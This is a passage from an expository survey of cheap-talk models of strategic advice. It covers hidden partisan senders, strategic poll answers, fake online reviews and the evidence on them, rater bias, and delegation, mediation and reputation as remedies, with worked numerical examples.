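When partisans make up more than a third of senders, they gain nothing by saying "certainly high" instead of "probably high". If they made up 40 percent and all said "certainly high", that message would be less persuasive than "probably high", and some would switch. In equilibrium, about 6 percent of the partisans say "probably high", which is just enough to make the two messages equally persuasive. Both then have a ratio of 1.69, as in the simpler example. The receiver no longer benefits from hearing how sure senders are that the answer is high, but "certainly low" still has a ratio of 19 because no partisan says it.

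If there are enough partisans on both sides, only the direction of a message matters. The receiver's best response is then to compare the number of senders on each side with a fixed threshold. This amounts to a qualified majority vote, though nobody has to impose the voting rule. In the example, this happens once half of all senders are partisans, split evenly between the two sides.

It can happen much sooner when certainty is rare. In Lahr and Winkelmann's example, only 5 percent of aligned senders are 95 percent sure, and most are 65 percent sure. If just 1 percent of senders are partisans, the ratio for a claim of near certainty falls from 19 to about 7. At 5 percent, the receiver can no longer tell the two most confident kinds of sender apart. At 25 percent, the largest share they plot, she can only count the reports on each side, and by their formula 20 percent would be enough.

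Hidden partisans affect whom the receiver should consult. Suppose she can hear from either 50 specialists, who each have a 5 percent chance of knowing the truth and otherwise know nothing, or 50 generalists, who are each right 60 percent of the time. If everyone is aligned with her, the specialists lead her to the right answer 96 percent of the time and the generalists 92 percent. If a tenth of each panel are hidden partisans, evenly split between the two sides, the specialists' figure falls to about 80 percent and the generalists' to about 90 percent. Lahr and Winkelmann prove a similar general result for senders who always learn something. With enough partisans, the panel whose signals are more informative on average is better, however unevenly the other panel's knowledge is spread.

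Lahr and Winkelmann also distinguish two kinds of damage that partisans do. The receiver loses a partisan's own information whether or not she can identify him, just as she would if he were incompetent. A hidden partisan also devalues the messages of the best-informed honest senders. They therefore expect the receiver to gain most from finding a specialist she has good reason to trust.

An interest group could exploit the second kind of damage by paying some experts to argue against its own position, so that real opponents look suspect. In the running example, suppose the makers of the product pay a tenth of all senders, who had been reporting honestly, to always say "low". The ratio of a "low" report then falls from 4 to 2.5.

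### Why a large poll can turn moderates into partisans

Most citizens who answer a poll fall between the fully aligned and fully partisan senders described above. In *Information Aggregation in Polls*, Morgan and Stocken (2008) study a policymaker who polls citizens with different information and ideologies. As Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2008) describe the model in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling*, each citizen has seen a private signal about how much of some policy is desirable and gives one of two answers. The policymaker has the median ideology, so some citizens want more of the policy than she does and others want less.

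Everyone can be honest in a poll only if it is small. Suppose the best level of spending is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that each citizen's signal is favourable with a probability equal to that level. If *n* citizens answer honestly and *k* of them report a favourable signal, the policymaker's best choice is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Changing one answer therefore moves spending by 1/(*n* + 2), a step that shrinks as the poll grows. A citizen who wants spending to be higher by *b* than the policymaker does will lie about an unfavourable signal if *b* is more than half of that step, just as the adviser with two possible investments did.

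A respondent with a bias of *b* = 0.05 answers honestly in a poll of up to eight people, because a lie would push spending further than he wants. In a larger poll, his answer moves spending so little that he can't overshoot, so he lies as a partisan would.

The policymaker may still learn the truth. Morgan and Stocken find an equilibrium in which centrists answer honestly and extremists give the answer that suits their ideology. As the poll grows, the share of centrists shrinks toward zero, but their number keeps rising. For example, suppose biases are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the policymaker knows each citizen's bias and disregards the extremists. Then about 9 people answer honestly in a poll of 100, and about 99 in a poll of 10,000.

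This requires enough citizens whose preferences are close to hers on both sides. If everyone she polls wants at least 0.05 more than she does, at most eight honest answers are possible in the example, however many people she asks.

Morgan and Stocken warn that standard polling statistics give wrong results when respondents are strategic, and they construct estimators that account for strategic answers. The running example shows the kind of correction needed. If 52 percent of 1,000 respondents say "high", a naive pollster reports 52 percent with a margin of error of about 3 points. But 40 percent of respondents would have said "high" whatever their impression, so the share of the rest with a favourable impression is (0.52 − 0.4)/0.6, or 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

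### Asking people what they want

In a public consultation, unlike in these polls, people report their own wishes rather than evidence about a shared fact. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, shows that they exaggerate even though the decision maker opposes none of them.

Suppose a mayor sets one level of health spending for everybody and wants it to be as close as possible to the average of the residents' ideal levels. Each resident's ideal level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only that resident knows it. If there is only one resident, the mayor does what the resident asks, so the resident tells the truth.

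With two residents, she averages their requests. A resident who wants 0.7 expects the other to ask for 0.5 on average, so an honest request would give an expected level of 0.6. If she believed him, he would do better to ask for 0.9, which would raise the expected level to 0.7. With ten residents, his honest request would give only 0.52, and even a request for the maximum would give 0.55. Kawamura proves that full honesty is impossible with two or more residents.

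The mayor can avoid the problem by asking each resident only whether he wants more than 0.5. A yes raises spending, so residents who want more than 0.5 prefer to say yes and the rest prefer to say no, however many people take part. No one can overstate how strongly he feels. The answers remove three quarters of the mayor's expected squared error in estimating the average wish.

Finer answers are possible, but they lose their value as the group grows. With four messages and two residents, the two middle messages cover wishes between about 0.42 and 0.58. With ten residents, they cover only 0.487 to 0.513, so almost everyone uses one of the two extreme messages. Kawamura (2007) suggests in *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents*, an earlier version of this work, that this is why organisations so often ask large groups whether they agree or disagree, even when opinions and policies vary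 by degree.

In the earlier version, exaggeration can also help the receiver. Suppose every sender wants a higher action than the receiver would choose for him. If senders are anonymous, she must treat them all alike, and each has only a small influence. Those with low needs then want to exaggerate downwards, which partly offsets their upward bias. When the bias is large, they may reveal enough extra information to outweigh the harm of treating everyone the same.

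### When more reports do not reveal the truth

In the running example, the receiver approaches certainty as reports accumulate because a fixed share of senders want exactly what she wants. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, shows how much this result depends on having such senders. In Chen's model, all senders have the same preferences, which differ from the receiver's in one kind of case.

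For example, shareholders might advise a manager on an acquisition by a non-binding vote. Everyone wants the deal if it is very good, and nobody wants it if it is bad. If it is mediocre, only the manager wants it, because she enjoys running a larger firm. Each shareholder has a noisy signal of the deal's quality.

If many shareholders voted according to their signals, the manager could tell whether the deal was bad, mediocre or good, and she would go ahead unless the number of approvals suggested it was bad. A single vote would change her decision only if that number fell between what a bad deal and a mediocre deal would produce. A shareholder who considered when his vote would matter would therefore conclude that the deal was mediocre at best, and he would vote against it whatever his signal.

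Chen proves that as the number of senders grows, each message must become almost uninformative. In any informative equilibrium, a sender with a bad signal always rejects the proposal, and one with a good signal approves it only rarely. The expected number of approvals stays below a fixed limit no matter how many senders vote, so the manager never fully learns the state and sometimes makes the wrong choice, even on proposals everyone would agree about.

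Even a tiny chance of a mediocre deal can make a large vote uninformative. Suppose signals are right 80 percent of the time when a deal is very good or bad. Suppose also that shareholders gain as much from a very good deal as they lose from a bad one, while the manager gains *t* times as much as she loses. Without mediocre deals, a large vote can reveal the truth to the manager as long as *t* is below 16. If mediocre deals have any positive probability and *t* is between 4 and 16, a large enough vote reveals nothing.

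### Do hidden partisans ever report honestly?

In *To Save Mobile Crowdsourcing from Cheap-talk*, Hao and Duan (2023) reach a much more hopeful conclusion about review platforms such as TripAdvisor and Waze. In their model, every user is a partisan. Each is equally likely to want the highest rating or the lowest, and the platform doesn't know which. All users know whether the service's quality is high or low. They send their reviews at the same time, and the platform then sets its rating equal to the expected quality.

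Hao and Duan describe an equilibrium in which users who want a low rating always say "low", while users who want a high rating report honestly. A single "high" review would prove that the service is good. In a second equilibrium, users who want a high rating always say "high", while those who want a low rating report honestly. Two more equilibria are the same except that the words "high" and "low" swap meanings. The platform's error would approach zero as more users joined. A lone partisan can't inform anyone about a single quantity that he always wants higher, so it would be surprising if hiding the direction of his bias made him honest.

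The claim is easy to test with numbers. Take two users, a 30 percent chance of high quality, and an average quality of 1 for a good service and −1 for a bad one. In the proposed equilibrium, the platform responds to any "high" review with a rating of 1. If both users say "low", either the service is bad or it is good and both users want a low rating. The platform's best rating is then

(0.3 × ¼ × 1 + 0.7 × (−1)) / (0.3 × ¼ + 0.7) ≈ −0.81.

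Suppose the service is bad and one user wants a high rating. The other user will say "low" whatever his bias. The rating is −0.81 if the first user is honest and 1 if he says "high", so honesty is not a best reply and this is not an equilibrium. Lying also raises the rating with any number of users, because a single "high" review always produces the top rating. The other three proposed equilibria fail for the same reason.

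The mistake is in how the proof tests deviations. Hao and Duan define equilibrium in the usual way, with each user taking the platform's response as given. But when they compare two patterns of behaviour, they recalculate the platform's response to the new one. Suppose the users who want a high rating switch from honesty to always saying "high". Under the recalculated response, reviews carry no information and the rating is always −0.4, so honesty looks better for these users because its expected rating is −0.26.

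The platform sees only the word "high", however, and in the proposed equilibrium it answers that word with 1. The comparison in the proof would be right if users could commit to a reporting rule, as the prosecutor advising a judge could. Anonymous reviewers have no such power. (The paper's separate multi-period scheme gives the power of commitment to the platform and does not rely on this argument.)

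The proposed rule could make a platform's ratings much less accurate. Hao and Duan calculate the expected squared error beyond what would remain if the platform knew whether the service was good or bad. By their formula, this excess error is at most 0.44 in the example, compared with 0.84 if the platform ignores all reviews. But if users who want a high rating respond to the rule by always saying "high", the rating is 1 whenever at least one such user is present, which happens three times out of four, and the excess error rises to about 2.35.

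Hao and Duan also use this kind of comparison to argue that universal honesty cannot be an equilibrium. They are right when there are two users, because the two may be opposed partisans, and no response by the platform to conflicting reviews would keep both honest. But with three or more users, universal honesty is an equilibrium if the platform believes the majority.

Honest reviewing is an equilibrium here only because no single review ever changes the rating. Suppose instead that there are three users and each misjudges the service 1 percent of the time. Any two of them will then disagree in about 2 percent of cases, and the third user's review will decide the rating. A user who wants a high rating will always say "high", since doing so sometimes helps him and never hurts. Users who want a low rating will always say "low", and the reviews will then reveal only what the users want.

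## How informative are online ratings when some reviewers are partisan?

Shoppers usually can't tell honest online reviews from ones the seller paid for. They also rarely read every review, and some believe whatever they read. Economists have modelled each of these problems, and they have also observed sellers buying fake reviews and measured the effects.

### Fake reviews that blend in

Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2021), in *Fake Reviews*, model a product that receives one review in each period, either genuine or fake. They prove that there is only one equilibrium, in which readers learn something in every period, though fake reviews slow their learning. In an earlier version, Herrera, Glazer and Perry's *Fake Persuasion*, readers can still pool the information in the reviews as long as some reviews are honest.

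Suppose that, in a single period, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, half of all reviews are fake, and genuine reviewers report the exact quality. If every fake reviewer gave a score of 1, readers would learn to ignore that score, because genuine reviewers almost never give exactly 1. Fake reviewers therefore spread their scores between 0.586 and 1 and use the higher ones more often. Every score in that range then leaves readers with the same estimate of quality, 0.586, which is also the highest estimate a single adviser could produce at these odds.

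Glazer and colleagues also prove that any attempt by the platform to manipulate reviews backfires. Le Quement and colleagues interpret this to mean that a platform can't do better than show every review. Suppose that in the one-period example the platform replaced exact scores with a thumbs up for quality above 0.5 and a thumbs down for anything lower. All the fake reviewers would choose thumbs up, which would raise the reader's estimate to 0.583, almost as high as before. But she could no longer tell a poor product from a terrible one, so her average squared error would rise from 0.057 to 0.0625.

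Fake reviews need not make ratings less informative if good sellers buy more of them than bad sellers do. *Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui, 2023) models a market where this is the case. Rational readers in the model learn more from ratings than they would without fakes, while credulous readers overestimate quality. Whether this happens in real markets depends on which sellers buy reviews.

### When some readers believe every review

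*Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) adds consumers who take every score at face value. Each consumer compares the product with an alternative whose value only she knows, and the fake reviewer wants her to buy the product. Naive consumers respond most to very high scores, so he posts those more often. Aware consumers know this and trust the highest scores least. In equilibrium the two effects cancel out, so every score he posts is equally likely to lead to a sale.

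The table applies Knapp's formulas to the case in which half of all reviews are fake.

| Naive readers | Lowest fake score | Average fake score | Aware reader's estimate after a score of 1 | Aware reader's squared error | Naive reader's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.0572 | 0.112 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.0565 | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.0540 | 0.146 |

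Without reviews, the average squared error would be 0.083. Reviews therefore make aware readers more accurate and naive readers less accurate.

When a campaign warns consumers about fakes, naive readers become rarer and fake reviewers choose more moderate scores. These scores mislead the remaining naive readers less, but they overlap with more of the genuine scores, so readers who were already aware learn slightly less. In this example, the average error across all readers still falls, from 0.100 when half are naive to 0.057 when almost none are.

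Knapp contrasts this with the model of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, in which awareness campaigns hurt the remaining naive readers because the sender exaggerates more as naive readers become rarer. Knapp supports his own prediction with evidence that credit ratings were more inflated in the boom before 2007, when he thinks more investors were inexperienced, than in the period that followed. Booms differ from busts in many other ways, so he has more convincing evidence in an experiment he cites, where participants who issued credit ratings biased them much less when the investors were more sophisticated.

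In the table, an aware reader learns less from a perfect score as naive readers become more common. When half are naive, she estimates quality at 0.76 after a score of 0.76 but at only 0.51 after a perfect one. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) studies when a higher displayed rating signals lower quality in this way. Sellers who buy their way into the top category lower its average quality, but their departure doesn't change the mix of quality among the sellers who stay behind. Suppose 90 percent of honest five-star sellers are good, compared with 80 percent of four-star sellers and 40 percent of three-star sellers. If enough three-star sellers buy a five-star rating to double the top group, only 65 percent of that group is good, so a shopper should prefer a four-star seller.

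Reviewers who want to help readers may respond by understating quality. Knapp shows that when quality is above the lowest score that fake reviewers use, such a reviewer reports that lowest score, because readers aware of the fake reviews would suspect anything higher. The understatement misleads naive readers, but it hurts them less than it helps aware ones.

If all honest reviewers did this, only fake reviews would have very high scores, so fake reviewers would stop giving such scores too. Naive readers would then choose as well as aware ones. For this to work, naive readers must make up less than 17 percent of the audience when half of all reviews are fake, or less than 52 percent when a tenth are. Knapp concludes that a campaign can succeed by reaching the people who write reviews, even if it misses the most naive readers.

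### Should the most reliable reviewers come first?

Le Quement and colleagues study a shopper who reads reviews one at a time, at a tiny cost for each. All the reviewers know the product's quality, but some are partisans who want her estimate of it to be as high as possible. As with a single adviser, she can trust any rating below the top one, so she keeps reading until she finds such a rating.

A partisan whose review appears early risks being exposed by an honest reviewer further down. He can avoid this by giving the second-highest rating, because the reader believes it and stops reading. Ratings can stay informative only if they are coarse enough to make this strategy unattractive.

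Suppose one of two reviewers is honest with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The table shows the best equilibrium for each way of ordering them.

| Order | Rating levels | Reader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliable reviewer first | 2 | 0.0439 |
| More reliable reviewer first | 3 | 0.0390 |
| Random, with the more reliable first 69% of the time | 4 | 0.0376 |

Four rating levels are too many when the more reliable reviewer always comes first, because a partisan in that position can do better than giving a worthless product the top rating. If he gives the top rating, there is a 60 percent chance that the other reviewer is also a partisan, and the reader's estimate ends up at 0.66. Otherwise, the other reviewer exposes him and the estimate ends up at 0.09. The average estimate is 0.44, but the second-highest rating would guarantee him an estimate of 0.47.

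When the order is random, the reviewer knows that his review might come last. If the shopper reads it, there is now a 68 percent chance that nobody will contradict him. The top rating is then worth 0.48 on average, so he prefers it, and four levels are possible.

In this example, the gain over putting the more reliable reviewer first is small. A platform would also lose this gain if it showed how reliable each reviewer is, because shoppers would then read the most reliable one first.

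Removing a suspect reviewer raises the chance that nobody honest is left, but it also reduces the remaining partisans' fear of exposure, which allows finer ratings. In the example, removing the less reliable reviewer raises the shopper's loss from 0.038 to 0.050. But if the reviewers were honest with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5, removing the less reliable one would reduce her loss from 0.0136 to 0.0111. These results assume that all reviewers use the rating scale the same way. They concern the order of reviewers, whereas real platforms can also sort reviews by their content.

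### Sellers who buy five stars

Fake reviews are hard to study because their writers disguise them. Early studies looked for them where the incentive to cheat was strongest. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared hotel reviews across platforms. *Suspicious Perfection* summarises their results as suggesting more self-promotion by independent hotels with single-property owners. Those hotels' nearby competitors also seemed to receive more negative reviews. Comparing platforms helps because a hotel is equally good on both, so a gap between its reviews that grows with the incentive to cheat points to manipulation. However, the comparison can't identify any particular review as fake.

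Luca and Zervas (2016) used reviews filtered out by Yelp as a stand-in for fake reviews. Restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to post fake praise, and those with more competitors were more likely to receive fake criticism. This evidence depends on how well Yelp's filter recognises fakes.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, directly observed Amazon sellers buying fake reviews from people they recruit in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller through PayPal, sometimes with an extra $5 to $10. Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, report that research assistants followed about 23 groups a week. The groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 seller posts a day.

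The assistants recorded a random sample of the products on offer, and He et al. tracked those products on Amazon. Average ratings, the number of reviews and sales rose as soon as a seller began recruiting reviewers. When the recruiting stopped, ratings and reviews fell again, and the products dropped in Amazon's sales ranking. Later reviews suggested that most of the sellers who bought reviews had low-quality products.

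Gandhi and Hollenbeck's calculations suggest why sellers whose products cost less to make are keener to buy fake reviews. For each one, the seller gives away a unit and pays tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. If the product sells for $25, the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover that cost when the product costs $15 to make, and 8.1 when it costs $20. Fake reviews therefore favour sellers who spend less on the product, the reverse of Spence's model, in which degrees favour able workers.

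Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, combine data on about 1,500 products with fake reviews with data on close competitors. Their 2024 draft estimates quality as the chance that a genuine customer leaves a positive review, which averages 0.41 for products with fake reviews and 0.64 for the others. To exclude fakes, they identified reviewers who had given five stars to several products whose sellers were known to buy reviews. By this measure, fakes raised the ratings of the products that had them by an average of 0.7 stars. Unlike in Yasui's model, fake reviews in this market do not indicate better products.

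### False information and mistrust

Fake reviews can harm shoppers by making bad products look good. They can also make shoppers doubt honest ratings and pass over good products. To separate these effects, Gandhi and colleagues needed to know how suspicious shoppers are of reviews.

In one survey, 401 people looked at Amazon product pages and were paid more the better they judged whether each seller had bought reviews. On average, they put the chance at 42 percent for sellers who had bought reviews and 39 percent for those who hadn't. They were most suspicious of products with high ratings, as the aware readers in Knapp's model would be. In a second survey of 100 people, most chose to read the reviews, but this didn't help them tell the two groups of sellers apart. Shoppers therefore know that fake reviews are common but can't tell which products have them.

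Gandhi and colleagues then estimated how demand responds to price and perceived quality, and simulated the market with and without each effect. The table, from the 2024 draft, shows changes relative to a market with neither fakes nor mistrust.

| Simulated market | Consumer welfare, prices fixed | Consumer welfare, prices adjust | Platform revenue, prices adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.73% | −0.79% | +0.69% |
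| No fake reviews, mistrustful shoppers | −0.04% | +0.15% | −1.74% |
| Fake reviews and mistrust | −0.78% | −0.68% | −0.96% |

False information does nearly all the harm to shoppers. Mistrust also leads them to make mistakes, but usually minor ones. Mistrust makes it harder for sellers to stand out through ratings, so they compete more on price, and in this version shoppers gain slightly overall. The 2025 version concludes only that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

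Honest sellers lose from both effects. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports the newer estimates, in which fake reviews raise unit sales by an average of 27.2 percent for sellers who use them and reduce honest sellers' unit sales by 4.4 percent.

The two versions differ on whether fake reviews help Amazon. The 2025 version concludes that they ultimately harm the platform. The 2024 draft says that they slightly increase revenue, but its own table shows a fall of about 1 percent. In that table, revenue is highest when there are fakes and shoppers trust them, and lowest when there are no fakes but shoppers remain suspicious. Amazon therefore has little short-term reason to remove fakes quietly, since it would lose the inflated sales without gaining any trust.

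These figures come from a simulation of markets selected because at least one seller was buying reviews, so they don't measure the harm across all of Amazon. The simulation also assumes that shoppers know how quality is distributed among honest and dishonest sellers.

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, by Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, gives a larger estimate of the harm from false information. In its experiment, 10,000 people in Britain chose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. One product was inferior, one superior and three average. Gandhi and colleagues report that fake reviews led more participants to choose low-quality products, at an estimated cost of 12 cents for each dollar spent. Because the experiment fixed prices and the range of choices, this estimate isn't directly comparable with the simulated effect on a whole market.

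Shoppers who rely on Amazon's automatic summaries may not avoid the problem. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that these summaries give fake reviews too much weight. After Amazon introduced the summaries, manipulators' sales ranks improved more than their competitors' did.

### Raters whom nobody pays

Raters can be partisan without a seller paying them. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum and colleagues, 2019) studied a Chinese professional services firm where employees scored everyone in their department from 0 to 10. Colleagues at the same level were rivals, because an employee had to rank in the top half of that group to qualify for promotion, as well as meet objective requirements such as experience and attendance.

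Huang and colleagues analyzed 7,778 ratings involving 153 employees between 2010 and 2014. Colleagues who were not rivals rated employees who met the objective requirements 0.17 points higher than those who did not, while rivals rated them 0.33 points lower.

Huang and colleagues describe this as rivals marking down their strongest competitors, but their estimates suggest that generosity to weaker competitors matters more. Rivals scored unqualified colleagues 0.44 points higher than other raters did, but qualified ones only about 0.06 points lower. But because promotion depends on rank, raising a weak competitor's score can hurt a strong one as much as lowering the strong one's score.

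The rivals' scores had limited influence because most ratings came from other people. The correlation between employees' overall scores and the scores they received from non-rivals was 0.98. When Huang and colleagues simulated promotions without the rivals' scores, the average chance of promotion barely changed. Gains and losses cancel out in that average, but nearly half of the employees saw no change. The firm knows which raters are rivals, so it can discount their scores more easily than a shopper can discount an anonymous review.

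Political loyalties can affect who gives a rating. *Selective rating* (2021) reports an experiment in which 1,021 people could rate the credibility of news outlets. Partisans rated more outlets when the outlets' politics differed from their own than when they matched. Mainstream outlets also received lower trust ratings when rating was voluntary than when it was compulsory. A voluntary system can therefore collect a disproportionate number of negative ratings from opponents even if everyone rates honestly.

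Raters may also inflate scores out of kindness. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, find that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain some of the rise, but *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, attributes at least 35 to 45 percent of the increase in one marketplace to lower standards among raters.

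One explanation for rising ratings is that most raters don't want to harm the person they rate, and how much a score harms someone depends on what future customers infer from it. If the average is 4.5 stars, four stars looks like criticism, so a mildly satisfied customer gives five. That raises the average and makes four stars look even worse. When one online marketplace introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid while their scores stayed private, but the scores began to rise once they became public.

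Readers can't correct for this inflation by subtracting it, because rating scales have a maximum, so good and excellent sellers eventually get the same score. Filippas and colleagues conclude that public ratings, as platforms usually design them, become less informative in the long run.

### Where ratings depart from cheap talk

In the basic cheap-talk model, the sender always sends a message, but most customers never write a review, and those who do aren't typical. *A Theory of Likes* (Benkert and Schmutzler, 2026) cites work by Acemoglu and colleagues showing that people who already favour a product are more likely to buy and review it. It also cites a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, which found that buyers withhold complaints when sellers can retaliate with a bad rating.

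Even if every review is honest, readers need to allow for differences in how often satisfied and dissatisfied customers post. Suppose 60 percent of customers are satisfied and half of them post a review, but only a tenth of the dissatisfied customers do. Then about 88 percent of the reviews are positive.

Most cheap-talk models assume that the receiver would know what to do if she knew the state. But a diner who learns that another customer liked a restaurant may still not know whether she would like it, because their tastes may differ. Benkert and Schmutzler separate what a "like" reveals about quality that everyone values from what it reveals about the rater's tastes.

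Suppose 10 percent of restaurants have good food and good service, 10 percent have neither, 40 percent have only good service and 40 percent have only good food. Four fifths of raters care mainly about service and the rest mainly about food, and each rater likes a restaurant if it is good at what he mainly cares about. Half of all restaurants have good food, but only 36 percent of those liked by a random rater do. A diner who cares only about food should therefore avoid a restaurant with a like, even though the rater was honest.

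Benkert and Schmutzler show that if raters like only excellent products, or like everything except terrible ones, their likes convey only shared judgements of quality. These extreme standards are best for consumers when tastes are evenly balanced, but a standard in between can be better when most people's tastes lean the same way. A platform that wants to maximise sales usually prefers a lenient standard.

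Fake reviews cost money, although honest customers can usually post for free. The cost helps explain why sellers mostly praise themselves instead of attacking rivals. To post a verified negative review, a seller has to pay the rival's full price, and some of the customers who leave the rival go to other competitors. Gandhi and colleagues find that attacking rivals this way is generally far less profitable than buying praise.

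Praise isn't credible just because it costs money, since weak sellers often gain the most from it and so have the most reason to pay. A penalty for fake reviews can make lying expensive without adding to the cost of honest reviews. In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation.

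## Can the receiver change the rules so that a biased sender reveals more?

Fines for fake reviews give senders a reason to be honest, but only a regulator can impose them. A receiver without that power may still be able to change how she takes advice. She can promise in advance how she will respond, bring in a third party, deal with the same sender repeatedly, or arrange payments between them.

The table compares some of these arrangements in the uniform-quadratic case with a bias of 0.1.

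| Arrangement | What it requires | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Nothing | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Best mediator | A neutral third party | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Sender decides | A promise not to overrule him | 0.010 | 0 |
| Sender decides, up to a cap | The same promise, with a limit | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| Advice repeated indefinitely | Great patience, and states that come to light | 0.0010 | 0.0048 |

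### Letting the sender decide

The receiver can use everything the sender knows by handing him the decision, an option that Dessein studied in 2002. The sender then always chooses 0.1 more than she would like, so she loses 0.1², or 0.01, in every state. In the uniform-quadratic case, delegating is better for her than one round of cheap talk whenever the sender could say anything informative, and also at biases between 0.25 and about 0.29, where he could only babble. At larger biases, she does better to decide alone.

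She can improve on this by forbidding any action above 0.9. A sender who sees a state above 0.8 would like a higher action than that, so he chooses 0.9. States between 0.8 and 1 average 0.9, so she would choose the same action if she knew only that the state was above 0.8. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove that no other binding rule does better, even one that makes some decisions by lottery. The best cap is 1 − *b*, and capped delegation beats deciding alone at any bias below 1/2.

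Both versions require the receiver to commit. If the sender chooses 0.5, the receiver can work out that the state is 0.4, and she would want to overrule him. If he expected this, he would ask for more, and his requests would be cheap talk again.

### Why a little noise can help

A mediator hears the sender in private and makes a recommendation, which the receiver is free to ignore. A mediator who only repeated the sender's words, or left some out, would add nothing, because the sender could do that himself. To be useful, the mediator has to make some recommendations at random.

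Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* how randomness can help even without a mediator. Suppose the sender's bias is 0.1 and each message he sends has a 1 in 126 chance of getting lost. He stays silent if the state is below 0.04, says "medium" if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and says "high" if it is above 0.32.

A receiver who hears nothing can't tell whether the sender stayed silent or his message was lost. There is an 84 percent chance that he stayed silent, in which case the state averages 0.02. If his message was lost, the state averages 0.52. Her best action is therefore 0.84 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.52 = 0.10. She responds to "medium" with an action of 0.18 and to "high" with 0.66.

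A sender at 0.04 wants 0.14, which is halfway between the receiver's responses to silence (0.10) and to "medium" (0.18), so he is just willing to stay silent. If messages never got lost, she would answer silence with 0.02, and he would say "medium" instead. The risk of loss raises her response to silence, so senders with low states have less reason to exaggerate.

If these three messages always reached her without error, her expected loss would fall from 0.0308 to 0.0280. Because some are lost without her knowing, it falls only to 0.0300. Goltsman and colleagues show that no mediator can do better, because the receiver's loss under mediation is at least *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for any bias up to 1/2.

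At a bias of 0.1, the best mediator therefore reduces her loss by less than 3 percent. The gain is greatest at a bias of 0.25, where plain talk is useless and mediation reduces her loss from 0.083 to 0.0625. At some biases, such as 1/8 and 1/18, noise doesn't help. Blume and colleagues also find many equilibria at any error rate, so noise helps only if the players settle on a good one.

### A conversation in place of a mediator

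Two people can sometimes create the useful randomness themselves. As Blume and colleagues describe, Krishna and Morgan showed in 2004 how the sender and receiver can do this in a two-stage conversation. With a bias of 0.1, it could go as follows:

1. The sender says whether the state is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the receiver chooses 0.1 and the conversation ends.
2. If it is above, each of them picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and they reveal their numbers at the same moment. They add the two numbers, subtracting 9 if the total exceeds 9.
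3. If the result is 5 or less, the sender says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.3 or 0.7. Otherwise they stop, and she chooses 0.6.

If one player picks at random, the conversation has a 5/9 chance of continuing whatever the other player picks. A sender at 0.2 wants an action of 0.3. If he says "below", the action is 0.1 and he loses 0.04. If he says "above", he has a 5/9 chance of getting the action he wants and a 4/9 chance of losing 0.09, so his average loss is also 0.04. The risk that the conversation will stop deters senders with lower states from saying "above".

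The receiver's expected loss is again 0.03. Goltsman and colleagues prove that unmediated conversation of this kind can match the best mediator at any bias below 1/8, but that no conversation of limited length can do so at biases between 1/8 and 1/2. The players must also stop at the point the numbers determine, even though the receiver would still like to know more.

### Building trust and spending it

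In these examples the receiver takes advice on only one decision. If she will need advice again, the sender may tell the truth now to keep her trust. In 1985 Joel Sobel studied a sender who might be a friend or an enemy of the receiver. Because she doesn't know which, an enemy could tell the truth at first so that she believes a later lie.

The investor should put $2 million into a weak project and $8 million into a strong one. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that her adviser shares her interests and a 10 percent chance that he works for a rival and gains whatever she loses. She makes two such decisions, and the second counts twice as much as the first. Before making the second, she learns whether the first project was weak or strong.

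If the rival's adviser lies about the first project and she believes him, he gains 36. She then knows he is not aligned and ignores him, so she invests 5 in the second project. He gains 9 from that, or 18 with the double weight, for a total of 54. If he tells the truth about the first project, he gains nothing from it, but she still thinks he is probably aligned. When he then calls a weak second project "strong", she invests 7.4 instead of 2. He gains 5.4², or about 29, and the double weight brings his total to about 58.

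He therefore tells the truth first and lies later, so the investor can safely believe either kind of adviser about the first project. But she learns little about him from a good record, since both kinds would have one. If the two decisions mattered equally, he would earn 45 by lying immediately and only 29 by waiting, so she could not fully trust even the first report.

### When an honest adviser lies to look honest

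Concern for reputation can also make an aligned adviser lie. Stephen Morris showed this in 2001 in a model where the receiver thinks her adviser may be biased in a known direction.

Suppose half of all advisers are partisans who always say "strong". The rest report honestly, but their information is right only 80 percent of the time. If an adviser calls a project "strong" and it turns out to be strong, the chance that he is honest is 44 percent. If he calls a strong project "weak", he was wrong, but he must be honest. A mistake can therefore leave him with a better reputation for honesty than a correct report would.

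An aligned adviser wants the investor to trust him on later projects because he wants those decisions to go well too. If the later decisions matter enough to him, he will call a strong project "weak". Partisans who want to influence later decisions have a reason to do the same. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) describes Morris's result that babbling becomes the only equilibrium when reputational concerns are strong.

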